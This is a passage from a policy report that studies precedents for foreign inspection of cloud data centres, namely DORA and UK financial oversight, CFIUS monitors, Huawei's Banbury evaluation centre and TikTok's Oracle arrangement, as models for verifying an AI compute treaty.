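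The new rules in September were less strict than that. They allowed escorted foreign workers from countries that were not adversaries, as ProPublica reported. Escorts now had to understand the technology they were giving access to, and providers had to log who took part, their countries of origin and the commands they ran.

Congress added a ban in the annual defense law that December. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes it as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as covering citizens of foreign countries of concern. The difference would matter to an international inspectorate, because a Chinese citizen working for it in Vienna would be covered under GovWin's description but might not be under Dudley and Burke's.

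The ban concerns the department's own cloud systems, so it would not stop a foreign inspector from entering an ordinary commercial hall. But *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), proposed by Representative Elise Stefanik of New York, sought to protect more than the data in those systems. It listed system configurations, network architecture, performance metrics and access logs, much of which an inspector checking workloads would also want. Congress may have enacted something different.

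The September rules for escorts could be useful in a treaty inspection, where the host's staff would probably accompany the inspectors. An escort who doesn't understand an inspector's equipment may let the inspector record too much or refuse everything unfamiliar. A technically qualified escort could allow the measurements needed to check compliance and explain any objections to other measurements. A detailed log would also help if the two sides later disagreed about what the inspector had done.

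### Classified work near commercial halls

Classified work makes foreign inspection harder, but how much harder depends on where the classified machines are. The easiest case is a classified region in its own building. Inspectors could visit a commercial data center elsewhere without coming near the classified machines, and no network would connect the two sites.

An inspector who studied the equipment and network layout in a commercial hall might learn something about a classified region hundreds of miles away, because DISA expects a level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. The US government could reduce this risk by letting inspectors see only what they need to count chips.

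Some military systems are much closer to commercial ones. DISA allows the department to place its equipment inside a commercial data center, in a separate room, a cage or at least a locked cabinet. Only authorized people can enter, using a badge or a biometric check, and the building's owner watches the outside with cameras. DISA also strongly recommends that the department put its own cameras inside. The guide adds that classified systems may need further protection.

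Inspectors could stay out of the locked room and count the chips in the rest of the building, but they would need some assurance that the room did not contain enough accelerators for a banned training run. They could start with its power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt per chip, so a room with a 200-kilowatt supply could run about 200. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the room would reach the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about five months. Ten H100s in a locked cabinet would take about eight years, though newer chips would be faster.

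Inspectors could ignore some small enclosures but would need to know more about a larger room. The room's power use might be secret, since a sudden rise could reveal that a military project had begun.

Unclassified military customers who share machines with other customers are the hardest tenants to separate. At level 4, DISA requires providers to be able to comply with a search-and-seizure request for another tenant's data without releasing the department's data, and vice versa. This suggests that one tenant can be examined without exposing other tenants' data. However, DISA wrote that requirement for requests under US law, and the government might not trust the same controls to protect its data from a foreign inspector with technical access to the shared machines.

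Physical separation protects secrets well during a chip count in commercial halls. It does much less to reassure the other countries in the treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat could put a banned training run in a classified region. DCSA's reviewers could enter the buildings and report that there was none, but a rival government would have little reason to believe them.

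## Inspection by foreign financial supervisors

Unlike the Defense Department's reviewers, Europe's financial supervisors do not work for the hyperscalers' own government. Supervisors are public authorities that have long had standing legal powers over banks, and European officials now have similar powers over the cloud providers that banks depend on. They can order AWS, Microsoft or Google to let them into a building in the European Union, and fine the company if it refuses. This is the closest arrangement to treaty inspection now in force.

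Supervisors worry that many banks now run important systems on the same few clouds. If one of those clouds failed for a day, customers of dozens of banks might be unable to make payments. Supervisors could order each bank to prepare for this, but for years they had no direct authority over the cloud providers.

### Audit rights in bank contracts

Supervisors first gained access to cloud providers through the providers' contracts with banks. A bank must satisfy its supervisor when it outsources important work, so the supervisor can influence the contract. In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, issued guidelines on outsourcing. They required a bank that outsourced a critical or important function to secure, for both itself and its supervisor, full access to the provider's relevant premises and an unrestricted right to inspect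 and audit. Hyperscalers had to grant these rights to win that business.

The EBA replaced those guidelines in September 2026 with ones that cover services other than information technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now governs cloud contracts and requires similar audit clauses.

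If every bank used its audit rights separately, a provider might have to host hundreds of teams asking much the same questions. The 2019 guidelines therefore allowed pooled audits, in which several customers of one provider agree on a scope, send a joint team and share the results. Each bank still has to decide whether the findings are good enough for its own purposes. European financial firms have audited AWS and Google Cloud, among others, through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Banks can also start from a provider's SOC 2 reports, but under the guidelines they should not rely on such reports alone over time.

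In a pooled audit, the customers choose the auditors, so the provider has less control than in a SOC 2 audit. The right to enter comes from a contract the provider signed, so it can in principle cover a building in any country. But the auditors work for paying customers who want the service to run well, and the provider has good commercial reasons to keep those customers happy.

Contract rights let each supervisor see a provider only through the banks in its own country. DORA's preamble says that separate audits by many authorities would prevent any of them from getting a complete picture and would burden providers with redundant requests. The EU therefore presented central oversight partly as a way to reduce the work for providers.

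### The EU's critical providers

DORA has applied since January 2025. Most of it tells banks, insurers and other financial firms how to manage their technology risks. It also allows three EU agencies to designate a technology provider as critical and oversee it directly. The agencies are the EBA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, and the European Securities and Markets Authority.

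On November 18, 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 technology providers as critical to the financial sector, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also lists Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

The agencies choose the providers from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They apply six numerical criteria, then five that require judgment. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) groups these criteria under four topics: the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that use the provider, how far those firms rely on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. A provider has six weeks to respond to the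 assessment before the agencies decide.

A provider left off the list can ask to join it. According to the EBA's *DORA oversight*, the application costs €50,000, and the agencies answer within six months. Some providers might apply because banks would find it easier to justify using a supervised supplier to their own supervisors.

One of the three agencies becomes the lead overseer for each critical provider. The EBA leads, for example, when banks hold most of the combined assets of a provider's financial customers. A joint examination team does much of the oversight work, with members from the three agencies and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's customers. National cybersecurity authorities can also send staff.

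An American company may therefore face a team of officials from several foreign countries, as it might under an international inspectorate. But the team's members work within one legal system and answer to the same court, and none comes from a country that the United States treats as an adversary.

The provider pays fees that cover the full cost of its oversight but, unlike in SOC 2 and FedRAMP, it doesn't choose its examiner.

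### Powers and penalties

The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) allows the overseer to demand information, carry out investigations and inspections, and recommend changes, which may concern software updates, encryption, contract terms or the use of subcontractors. The overseer can also require reports on what the provider has done about the recommendations.

The recommendations are not binding. A provider has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If the overseer finds the explanation inadequate, it publicly names the provider and describes the problem. National supervisors can then warn the banks that use the service and, as a last resort, order them to suspend or end their use.

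The overseer can fine a provider for withholding documents, refusing an inspection or otherwise obstructing its work, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The provider first gets at least 30 days to comply. After that, the overseer can charge up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months.

For a provider with annual turnover of €300 billion, the maximum penalty would be about €8 million a day, or about €1.5 billion over six months. That is half a percent of a year's turnover, which a hyperscaler could afford. The threat that supervisors might order European banks to leave the provider is probably more serious, because it could lose their business for years and other customers would notice.

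### Entering a data center in the EU

The European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) gives inspectors with a written authorization the right to enter any of the provider's business premises, land or property. They can also seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires, which stops anyone from removing or changing evidence.

The overseer normally gives reasonable notice, but it can inspect without notice in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. Its decision to inspect must state the inspection's subject, purpose and starting date, and the provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision.

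The agencies' guide describes the usual stages of an inspection. The team reviews the information it already has, chooses the areas to examine and looks for gaps that only a visit could fill. After collecting evidence on site, it writes a report and gives it to the provider to check. The two sides discuss the main findings at a closing meeting, and the overseer issues any recommendations within three months of completing the inspection.

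Inspectors visit partly to check whether the information a provider has reported is reliable. If a provider has told the overseer that a second site would take over when the first lost power, inspectors might trace the power lines at both sites, ask for the records of the last test and question the engineers who ran it. FedRAMP's assessors do similar work but don't have the power to seal a room.

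Inspectors can examine all the systems, networks, devices and data that the provider uses to deliver services to financial customers, or that contribute to those services. The second category could be wide, because the software that assigns machines to a bank also assigns them to the provider's other customers. In principle, these foreign officials can therefore look quite deeply into a hyperscaler's systems without its consent.

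### A data center in Virginia

A European bank may also depend on data centers outside Europe. For example, a bank in Frankfurt might use an AWS service that relies partly on a data center in northern Virginia, and the lead overseer might want to know whether the service would survive a fire there.

Under DORA, financial firms in the EU can use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. The overseer must first direct its questions to that subsidiary, and can demand information about services to EU financial firms even if the provider stores it outside the EU. The overseer might therefore obtain the Virginia building's fire plans and maintenance records without sending anyone to the United States.

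If that is not enough, the European Union's *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022), which is Article 36 of DORA, allows a visit on four conditions:

1. **The overseer needs the visit.** It must consider the inspection necessary to do its job fully and effectively, after finding that its work in Europe cannot answer the question.
2. **The visit concerns EU financial firms.** The inspection must relate directly to services for them. A neighboring hall that only trained AI models for an American company would normally be out of scope.
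3. **The provider consents.** AWS can say no.
4. **The host authority does not object.** The overseer must officially notify the relevant US authority, which can block the visit. Article 36 does not specify which authority that would be.

Even if everyone agrees, the inspectors have fewer powers in Virginia than in Europe, as the table shows.

| | Site in the EU | Site in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
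| Does the provider have to consent? | No | Yes |
| Can a foreign authority block the visit? | No | Yes |
| Can inspectors enter the building? | Yes | Yes, if the conditions are met |
| Can they seal rooms or records? | Yes | No |
| Can they examine and copy records? | Yes | Yes, if the conditions are met |
| Can they summon company representatives to answer questions? | Yes | No, but they can interview people who agree |
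| What can happen if the provider refuses? | Daily fines, and possibly orders to banks to end their contracts | The overseer relies on the evidence it has and takes the missing visit into account |

The last row means that AWS would be under some pressure to consent. If it refused to let the inspectors in, the overseer would have to record what it could not establish and consider this in its recommendations. The recommendations might then be less favorable, and they would go to the supervisors of AWS's European customers.

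The EU also has to make a cooperation arrangement with the US authority that sets out how the two sides would coordinate inspections and exchange information, and how an American official could accompany the inspectors if needed. The arrangement would not create legal obligations for the EU or its member states.

Soon after the first designations, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that European regulators' control over American cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

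Article 36 is the part of DORA most relevant to an AI treaty because it covers inspections outside the EU. EU supervisors can compel an American company such as AWS to accept an inspection at a data center inside the EU, but not at one in Virginia. AWS might still agree to an inspection there. The EU had little choice about this limit, because a government generally cannot use compulsory powers in another country without that country's permission. An AI treaty could provide that permission in advance.

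### The UK regime

The United Kingdom has built its own system since leaving the EU. The Treasury decides which companies are critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK's financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee these companies together.

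The rules took effect on January 1, 2025. The Treasury's first four designations came into force 18 months later, on July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, based in Luxembourg; Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, both based in Ireland; and Oracle Corporation UK Limited, the only British company of the four. British regulators therefore oversee American groups partly through companies in third countries.

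In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to the firms it designates as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to remain small.

Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. Much of the oversight is desk work. The companies assess themselves, and the regulators review the results, hold meetings, study particular risks in depth and take part in exercises that simulate an outage. The regulators also have legal powers to gather information, investigate and enter premises. They can use "skilled persons," outside experts who examine a company and report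 on it.

The regulators have not settled how to recover the cost of oversight. They asked for views in November 2026, with responses due by January 19, 2027. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they want data on providers' income from the services the regulators oversee.

### How the companies responded

The companies responded politely to the UK designations. In the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, Microsoft said it was fully committed to complying with the oversight requirements. AWS said it supported the authorities' objectives and would comply with all applicable regulations. Oracle promised to work closely with the regulators.

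Google Cloud, the most enthusiastic of the four, said it was confident that the regime could improve resilience and trust, provided there was "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement." Bloomberg, designated in the second round, said that a coherent global approach would be key. Companies often ask for this when they expect several regulators to request the same information in different formats.

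None of these statements mentions inspectors entering a data center. The companies were also speaking publicly about rules they could no longer prevent, mostly in the government's own press release. Few companies would complain in that setting about a regulator they were about to deal with.

In the consultation before the UK rules, the regulators received 62 responses from providers, financial firms, trade associations, consultancies and law firms. The regulators said that providers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted the providers to be more accountable and share more information.

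This supports the familiarity thesis, which suggests that companies object mainly to expense and disruption, but only modestly, because the summary covers many kinds of provider and the rules came from a close ally of the United States. A provider with deeper worries about foreign officials might also have raised them privately or with the US government.

### The EU-UK memorandum

The same companies now answer to both the European Supervisory Authorities and the UK financial authorities, which agreed in January 2026 on how to coordinate. Their *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination* covers inspections by either side in the other's territory.

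EU overseers can visit a site in Britain only if the four conditions of Article 36 are met, including that the provider consents and the relevant UK authority does not object. For a company that both sides have designated, the EU overseers may assume there is no objection if the UK authorities haven't responded within 15 business days.

The terms differ when British regulators want to visit a site in the EU. The memorandum asks them to tell their EU counterparts whether, as far as they know, the provider has consented, but it does not make consent a condition. It also gives the EU agencies no explicit right to object. Pinsent Masons' *DORA and UK inspection powers differ, EU-UK agreement highlights* points out this difference, and one of the firm's lawyers warns that it leaves companies unsure how to respond.

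The memorandum is not legally binding and gives nobody new powers, so British inspectors cannot use it to force their way into a data center in Dublin. Either side can refuse to cooperate if helping would break its own laws, be too burdensome or go against the public interest. Florian Elsinghorst, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Düsseldorf, adds that the UK regulators would have to deal with the national authority in the country concerned. In Germany that would be BaFin, the financial regulator.

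For routine visits in either direction, the visiting side should give the other side's authorities at least six weeks' notice, and at least three weeks' notice of other visits. It should state the visit's purpose, scope and expected dates, and name the participants. Regulators can give this much notice because they are mostly looking for weaknesses that would still be there six weeks later, but an operator conducting a banned training run could do a lot to hide it in that time.

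Under the memorandum, the regulators also treat what they exchange as confidential and normally need written permission before passing sensitive information to outsiders. A regulator legally required to disclose such information should inform the other side and, if that side does not consent, take reasonable steps to resist. But the regulators can share the information with certain other public authorities just by notifying the side that supplied it, in some cases up to 15 days later. A provider that shows a document to one regulator therefore can't be sure how many officials will eventually read it.

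All this paperwork was necessary even between friendly neighbors with similar laws on critical providers and secrecy rules that the EU agencies had judged equivalent. An arrangement with a rival government would need much more.

### No reported inspection so far

The DORA overseers met the public at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, about a year after the first designations. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) describes the overseers' power to inspect providers but reports no on-site inspection of a hyperscaler. Financial News's account of the UK regime, which by then was less than five months old, does not report one either.

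An inspection could have taken place without becoming public, especially if it went smoothly. The overseers send their recommendations to the provider and the relevant supervisors but do not publish them. They name a provider if it rejects a recommendation without a good enough explanation, and they normally disclose fines.

The lack of a reported inspection weakens the precedent considerably. AWS, Google and Microsoft have continued to serve European banks under a law that lets foreign officials enter their buildings, so they evidently tolerate this power. No one yet knows how they would respond if a team arrived and asked to seal a server room. They might cooperate fully, or their lawyers might argue over the scope of every request.

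### Resilience and financial services only

Both regimes also limit what the officials can ask about. Under DORA, the overseer examines technology services to regulated financial firms and the risks those services create. The UK regulators look only at the resilience of important services to the financial sector, and the government says they do not oversee the companies' wider operations.

These limits make oversight easier to accept because neither the provider nor the supervisor wants the service to fail. A provider that learns of a weak backup system can improve its product by fixing it. The two may disagree about the cost of the repair, but the provider, unlike a state cheating on a treaty, usually has little reason to hide the whole system.

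The limits also prevent supervisors from inspecting much of what an AI treaty would cover. A cluster that only trained new models and served no bank would normally be outside both regimes. Even in a data hall that served banks, an inspector could ask whether the accelerators had backup power but would have no obvious reason to ask how much computation another tenant had used.

This oversight may extend to AI developers as banks use more AI. Officials at the Paris conference said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in the future. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported that DORA could apply to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of designated providers, and the officials gave no timetable.

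Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. If so, some developers may consider foreign supervision worthwhile when it helps them win banks as customers. But this is the overseer's account, and the companies may have done little more than ask what membership would involve.

Designation would allow European officials to examine how a developer of advanced AI runs the systems that banks use. They might ask what would happen to those banks if a model went offline or an update suddenly changed its answers. The developer might then have to explain how it tests new versions and where the model runs. Those topics are closer to the subject of an AI treaty than anything supervisors now ask a cloud provider. But the officials would still have no mandate to look for a secret training run, and they would still need the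 company's consent to inspect a data center in Virginia.

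## Outside monitors under national security agreements

An outside monitor is a third party that watches a company under an agreement with a government that does not fully trust the company's owner. Like an auditor, the monitor checks whether the company is careful, but it must also consider whether the owner might use the company against the country it operates in. British and European supervisors, by comparison, have no particular reason to think that AWS would sabotage a bank. The government makes monitoring a condition of doing business in the country, and the monitor reports to that government, whereas resident evaluators at AI companies come at the company's invitation.

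Outside monitors work amid the kind of distrust that treaty inspectors would face between rival states. In the two best-documented cases, Huawei in Britain and TikTok in the United States, a Western government was watching a Chinese company. Neither company is a hyperscaler.

### How a CFIUS agreement works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. Its members are the heads of several federal agencies, and the Treasury chairs it. If the committee thinks it can manage the risks of a deal, it may negotiate a national security agreement (also called a mitigation agreement) with the companies. For example, the companies might promise to keep customer data in the United States or to keep the foreign owner's staff out of certain buildings. At the end of 2023 the committee was monitoring 246 such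 agreements, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025).

CFIUS can use a mitigation agreement only if other laws do not deal adequately with the risk, the agreement would resolve it, and officials can verify that the companies are complying. The Treasury coordinates the monitoring and assigns at least one other agency with an interest in the deal. These agencies can inspect sites, demand reports and investigate possible violations.

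People inside the company do much of the daily work. The company often has to appoint a security officer, and sometimes a security director or a board observer. The committee expects these appointees to act in what they reasonably believe is the US national security interest, and to meet officials without other company representatives present. Some agreements also bar the foreign investor from any active role and give its votes to a proxy, much as the ownership rules for cleared contractors do.

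The government may add an outside monitor, usually a consulting or security firm. According to a monitoring firm's article on JD Supra, this is most likely when the company holds sensitive data or a lot of data, the foreign investor is very active, or the case is prominent. The company normally pays the monitor, which gives the monitor the same financial tie to the company as a SOC 2 auditor. But the government has to approve the choice, so the company cannot simply hire a more agreeable monitor.

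If a foreign parent has promised to stay out of its American subsidiary's customer database, the monitor could compare the access logs with the list of authorized staff, interview the administrators, and check whether a supplier had given the parent another way in. *Successful CFIUS Monitorships* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) lists written rules that make this easier, including those for handling data, managing suppliers and communicating electronically. The company must also have a process for reporting incidents to CFIUS.

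The committee learns of violations mainly from its own requests for information, from companies that report themselves, and from public tips, according to Covington's *Observations on CFIUS Mitigation and Enforcement* (2022). It can fine violators but does not have to. The Treasury Department (2024) proposed new rules on maximum fines and on deadlines for companies to respond to draft agreements. GAO (2024), the congressional watchdog, made five recommendations for improving how the committee monitors and enforces its agreements, and the Treasury accepted them.

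The president can go beyond a fine and order a foreign owner to sell the business, so an owner that refuses a monitor risks losing its American business.

### Huawei's evaluation center in Banbury

Britain had an unusually intrusive arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its engineers examined Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses that could endanger British networks.

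Huawei owned and funded the center, but the British government controlled much of its work. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* explains that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sponsored the staff's security clearances and approved the annual program of work. The center had 39 employees at the end of 2020. All of them had to obtain the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it.

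An oversight board supervised the center from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from Huawei, the government and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

Each year the British government paid Ernst & Young to audit the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 the auditors judged the controls effective but found that Huawei had been late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware requested that year. They had reported similar delays before. The board accepted that the delays had not harmed the center's work, but a less cooperative company could use slow deliveries to obstruct a monitor without refusing a request.

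The center's engineers also had to know that the source code they inspected matched the software running in British networks, because a company could show them clean code and install something else. The NCSC therefore wanted "binary equivalence," which means that engineers can link the two and explain any differences. Huawei achieved this for eight product builds in 2020, ten years after the center opened, and promised it for all new official releases sold to British carriers. Treaty inspectors who read a developer's training code would need similar proof that the developer had run it.

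### Why the board gave only limited assurance

The board's early reports were favorable, and its 2016 annual report concluded that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. Two years later, its report on 2017–18 offered "only limited assurance" because the center's work had exposed new problems in Huawei's engineering. Yet the center had become more capable in the meantime, according to Computer Weekly's *UK alerted to potential cyber risks of Huawei equipment*, so the board's earlier confidence may have come partly from not having looked closely enough.

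In 2019 the board reported further significant faults and again gave limited assurance. Li and Soo noted in the *South China Morning Post* that the board did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference. According to Converge Digest, the board described a flaw of "national significance" in 2020 and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to fix the underlying problems.

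One problem was that Huawei's equipment contained an old operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left about a quarter to fix. The center had also found that very poor code caused critical weaknesses in equipment for fixed-line connections. Huawei corrected the weaknesses and rewrote some of the code.

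The HCSEC Oversight Board acknowledged this progress in 2021 and said Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the center reported during 2020. But the center kept finding new ones, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board's members, including Huawei executives, unanimously agreed to the report.

The board could give only limited assurance because repairing known faults gives little evidence about undiscovered ones. A company that writes poor code will keep producing new weaknesses, which a hostile government could exploit even if it hadn't planted them. Poor code also makes sabotage harder to spot, since a planted weakness can look like another mistake.

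### Huawei's removal from British 5G

In January 2020 the British government decided that phone companies could keep using Huawei equipment under certain conditions, including that the center continue its work. In May the United States tightened its export rules, restricting Huawei's access to products made abroad with American technology. The NCSC worried that it and the center could no longer give enough assurance about some Huawei products. On July 14 it advised phone companies to stop buying those products, and the government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from British 5G networks by 2027.

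The center had not found sabotage. Huawei lost its place after a decision in Washington that neither the company nor its monitors could control. American sanctions also made the center's work harder, because they applied to the Huawei unit that ran it. To keep the center running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company in November 2020.

Years of poor findings probably hurt Huawei, and a better record might have made ministers more willing to resist American pressure. But even with excellent findings from Banbury, the NCSC would not have known what would be inside products that Huawei had to redesign because of the sanctions.

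### TikTok's plan for Oracle

TikTok, a video app, had about 170 million monthly users in the United States in 2024. ByteDance, a company based in Beijing, owned it outright. American officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or secretly change which videos they saw.

D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the long search for an agreement. In August 2020 CFIUS found TikTok's proposals inadequate, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business. TikTok sued. The Biden administration then negotiated with the company through 2021 and 2022, in at least 14 meetings or calls. TikTok submitted its final proposal in August 2022. The plan, known as Project Texas, had four main parts:

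- A new American subsidiary would run the sensitive parts of the business, and the government would approve its key managers.
- ByteDance would lose access to most personal data about American users, except under strict procedures. It could still receive public posts and certain other data, such as encrypted phone numbers.
- Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos. It would have 180 days to complete its first review.
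- The government could temporarily shut TikTok down for certain violations, such as running code that nobody had reviewed.

Under this plan, engineers in China could still have written updates to the algorithm, but Oracle would have examined them as part of its review of the app's code. As the outside monitor, Oracle would therefore have had deep technical access and unusually strong support from the government's shutdown power. TikTok said no other CFIUS agreement contained a remedy as strong as that power.

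### Why officials rejected the plan

The most basic objection to the plan was that ByteDance would keep developing the software and some American data would still flow to China. Officials also thought the subsidiary's staff would give in to pressure from ByteDance, and they doubted that the government had the visibility or the resources to check compliance. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the plan would have required the government to trust ByteDance, which the government had judged it could not do.

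Officials discussed the code review with Oracle at length and still doubted that it would be adequate. They added that ByteDance could misuse TikTok's ordinary features even if Oracle verified every line of code. For example, TikTok staff use a tool called "heating" to promote chosen videos. A reviewer could confirm that the tool worked as described without learning whether staff were promoting a singer or a message from the Chinese government. The Justice Department (2024) told the court that nobody could tell in real time, from the videos shown, whether the algorithm was working normally or under malign influence.

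Officials could use the shutdown power only after detecting a violation, and only for a short list of violations. They could not shut TikTok down simply because intelligence agencies had become worried.

TikTok disputed these judgments. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and the court upheld it that December. The judges said they should not replace the government's view of a national security risk with their own, and they did not decide whether Oracle's review would have worked.

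TikTok had started parts of the plan voluntarily. In a report included in papers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024), a House committee said the work was unfinished in March 2024 and that employees in Beijing could still access American users' data. The committee also cited press reports that ByteDance employees had used TikTok data to track the locations of particular Americans. Officials therefore had reasons to distrust ByteDance beyond its nationality.

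### The 2026 joint venture

The eventual settlement changed the safeguards and gave TikTok's American app a new owner, a joint venture that took over in January 2026. The table compares this arrangement with the 2022 plan, using the court's account, a statement published by the investment firm Silver Lake, and a Justice Department legal opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026).

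| | 2022 plan | 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance owns all of it | ByteDance owns 19.9%; Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX own 15% each; other investors own the rest |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it | The venture retrains, tests and updates it using American data |
| American users' data | Oracle stores it; ByteDance can receive some | Oracle stores it; ByteDance's outside staff and systems may not access it directly |
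| Source code review | Oracle | The venture, with Oracle's help |

Fortune (2026) calls ownership the key difference between the venture and Project Texas. Ownership changed less than ByteDance's 19.9% stake suggests, because affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were due to hold another 30.1%, according to Fortune (2025). The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless describes the venture as majority-owned by American investors, and most of its directors are American.

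Oracle now owns part of the company whose code it helps to review. It may know the system better than any outsider, but a serious finding could reduce the value of its investment. The company also hires outside cybersecurity experts to audit its program. The September 2025 executive order approving the deal made the attorney general the government's representative, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. The order also described close monitoring of software, algorithms and data flows.

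In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an earlier ban on TikTok on government devices did not cover the new version. The office took many of its facts about security from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. In August the White House budget director lifted the ban and notified federal agencies (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

Critics were unconvinced. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) saw "very little benefit for very high risk," as quoted in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026). Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) argued that the supposed dangers vanished once President Trump's friends received a controlling stake.

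American officials had rejected years of detailed proposals from a company they distrusted, then accepted a letter from its successor's lawyer. The change of ownership probably explains much of this, but the new president also wanted TikTok to stay. The government chose to replace the operator rather than monitor the old one more closely, as some governments do when they require local companies to run foreign cloud services.

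### Access, findings and trust

Huawei and ByteDance were both willing to open their source code to outsiders, which is far more access than a treaty inspector would need to count chips. In Banbury, this access produced ten years of specific findings about Huawei, but the British government still did not trust the company. The prospect of similar access did not persuade the American government to trust ByteDance either.

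But a monitor can be useful without creating trust. Huawei repaired weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed in British networks, and phone companies learned which equipment to replace. The law firm Skadden (2019) called the board's 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's products that any national government had made. British ministers could discuss known defects as well as suspicions about China. A treaty inspectorate that found undeclared accelerators would likewise have done its job, even if the governments trusted each other less afterward.

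Monitors can settle some questions much more easily than others. The Justice Department contrasted TikTok's plan with other security agreements, in which officials could insist on clear, checkable limits, such as keeping a foreign owner out of a building. Counting accelerators is similarly clear. Deciding what a training run is for could be more like reviewing TikTok's code, because inspectors might understand the program and still not know how its owner meant to use the result. A treaty that limits the amount of computation would avoid some of that difficulty, since inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

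The Huawei case poses a problem for the intrusion thesis. Huawei accepted deep scrutiny by people whom a foreign intelligence agency had helped choose, and kept accepting it as the public findings got worse. It had a strong reason to do so, because Britain could shut it out of a valuable market. A treaty inspectorate could not shut AWS out of a market, so the US government would have to apply that pressure.

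## Data centers run by local companies in China and Europe

Britain kept Huawei in its networks for years by having a monitor check the company's work, whereas China required AWS and Microsoft to leave their mainland data centers to local operators. A local operator is a domestic company that runs a foreign provider's cloud technology under its own license and control. Chinese officials then have less need to inspect AWS or Microsoft, because the companies in charge of the machines are Chinese and have to obey those officials.

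France has a version of this for cloud services that handle sensitive data, and French companies now run Microsoft's and Google's technology. In both countries, the American companies gave up far more control than an auditor or a financial supervisor asks for, but only over separate data centers. A treaty inspector would mostly want to see the companies' main data centers.

### China's ownership rules

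A company needs a telecom license to sell cloud services in mainland China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China to relax foreign ownership restrictions in telecom sector*, only a company based in China can apply, and Chinese investors must own at least half of it. White & Case's *Breaking barriers* describes a stricter rule for data centers. Before 2024, foreign investors generally could not own or operate them outside the island province of Hainan, although qualifying investors from Hong Kong and Macau could hold a stake of up to 50%.

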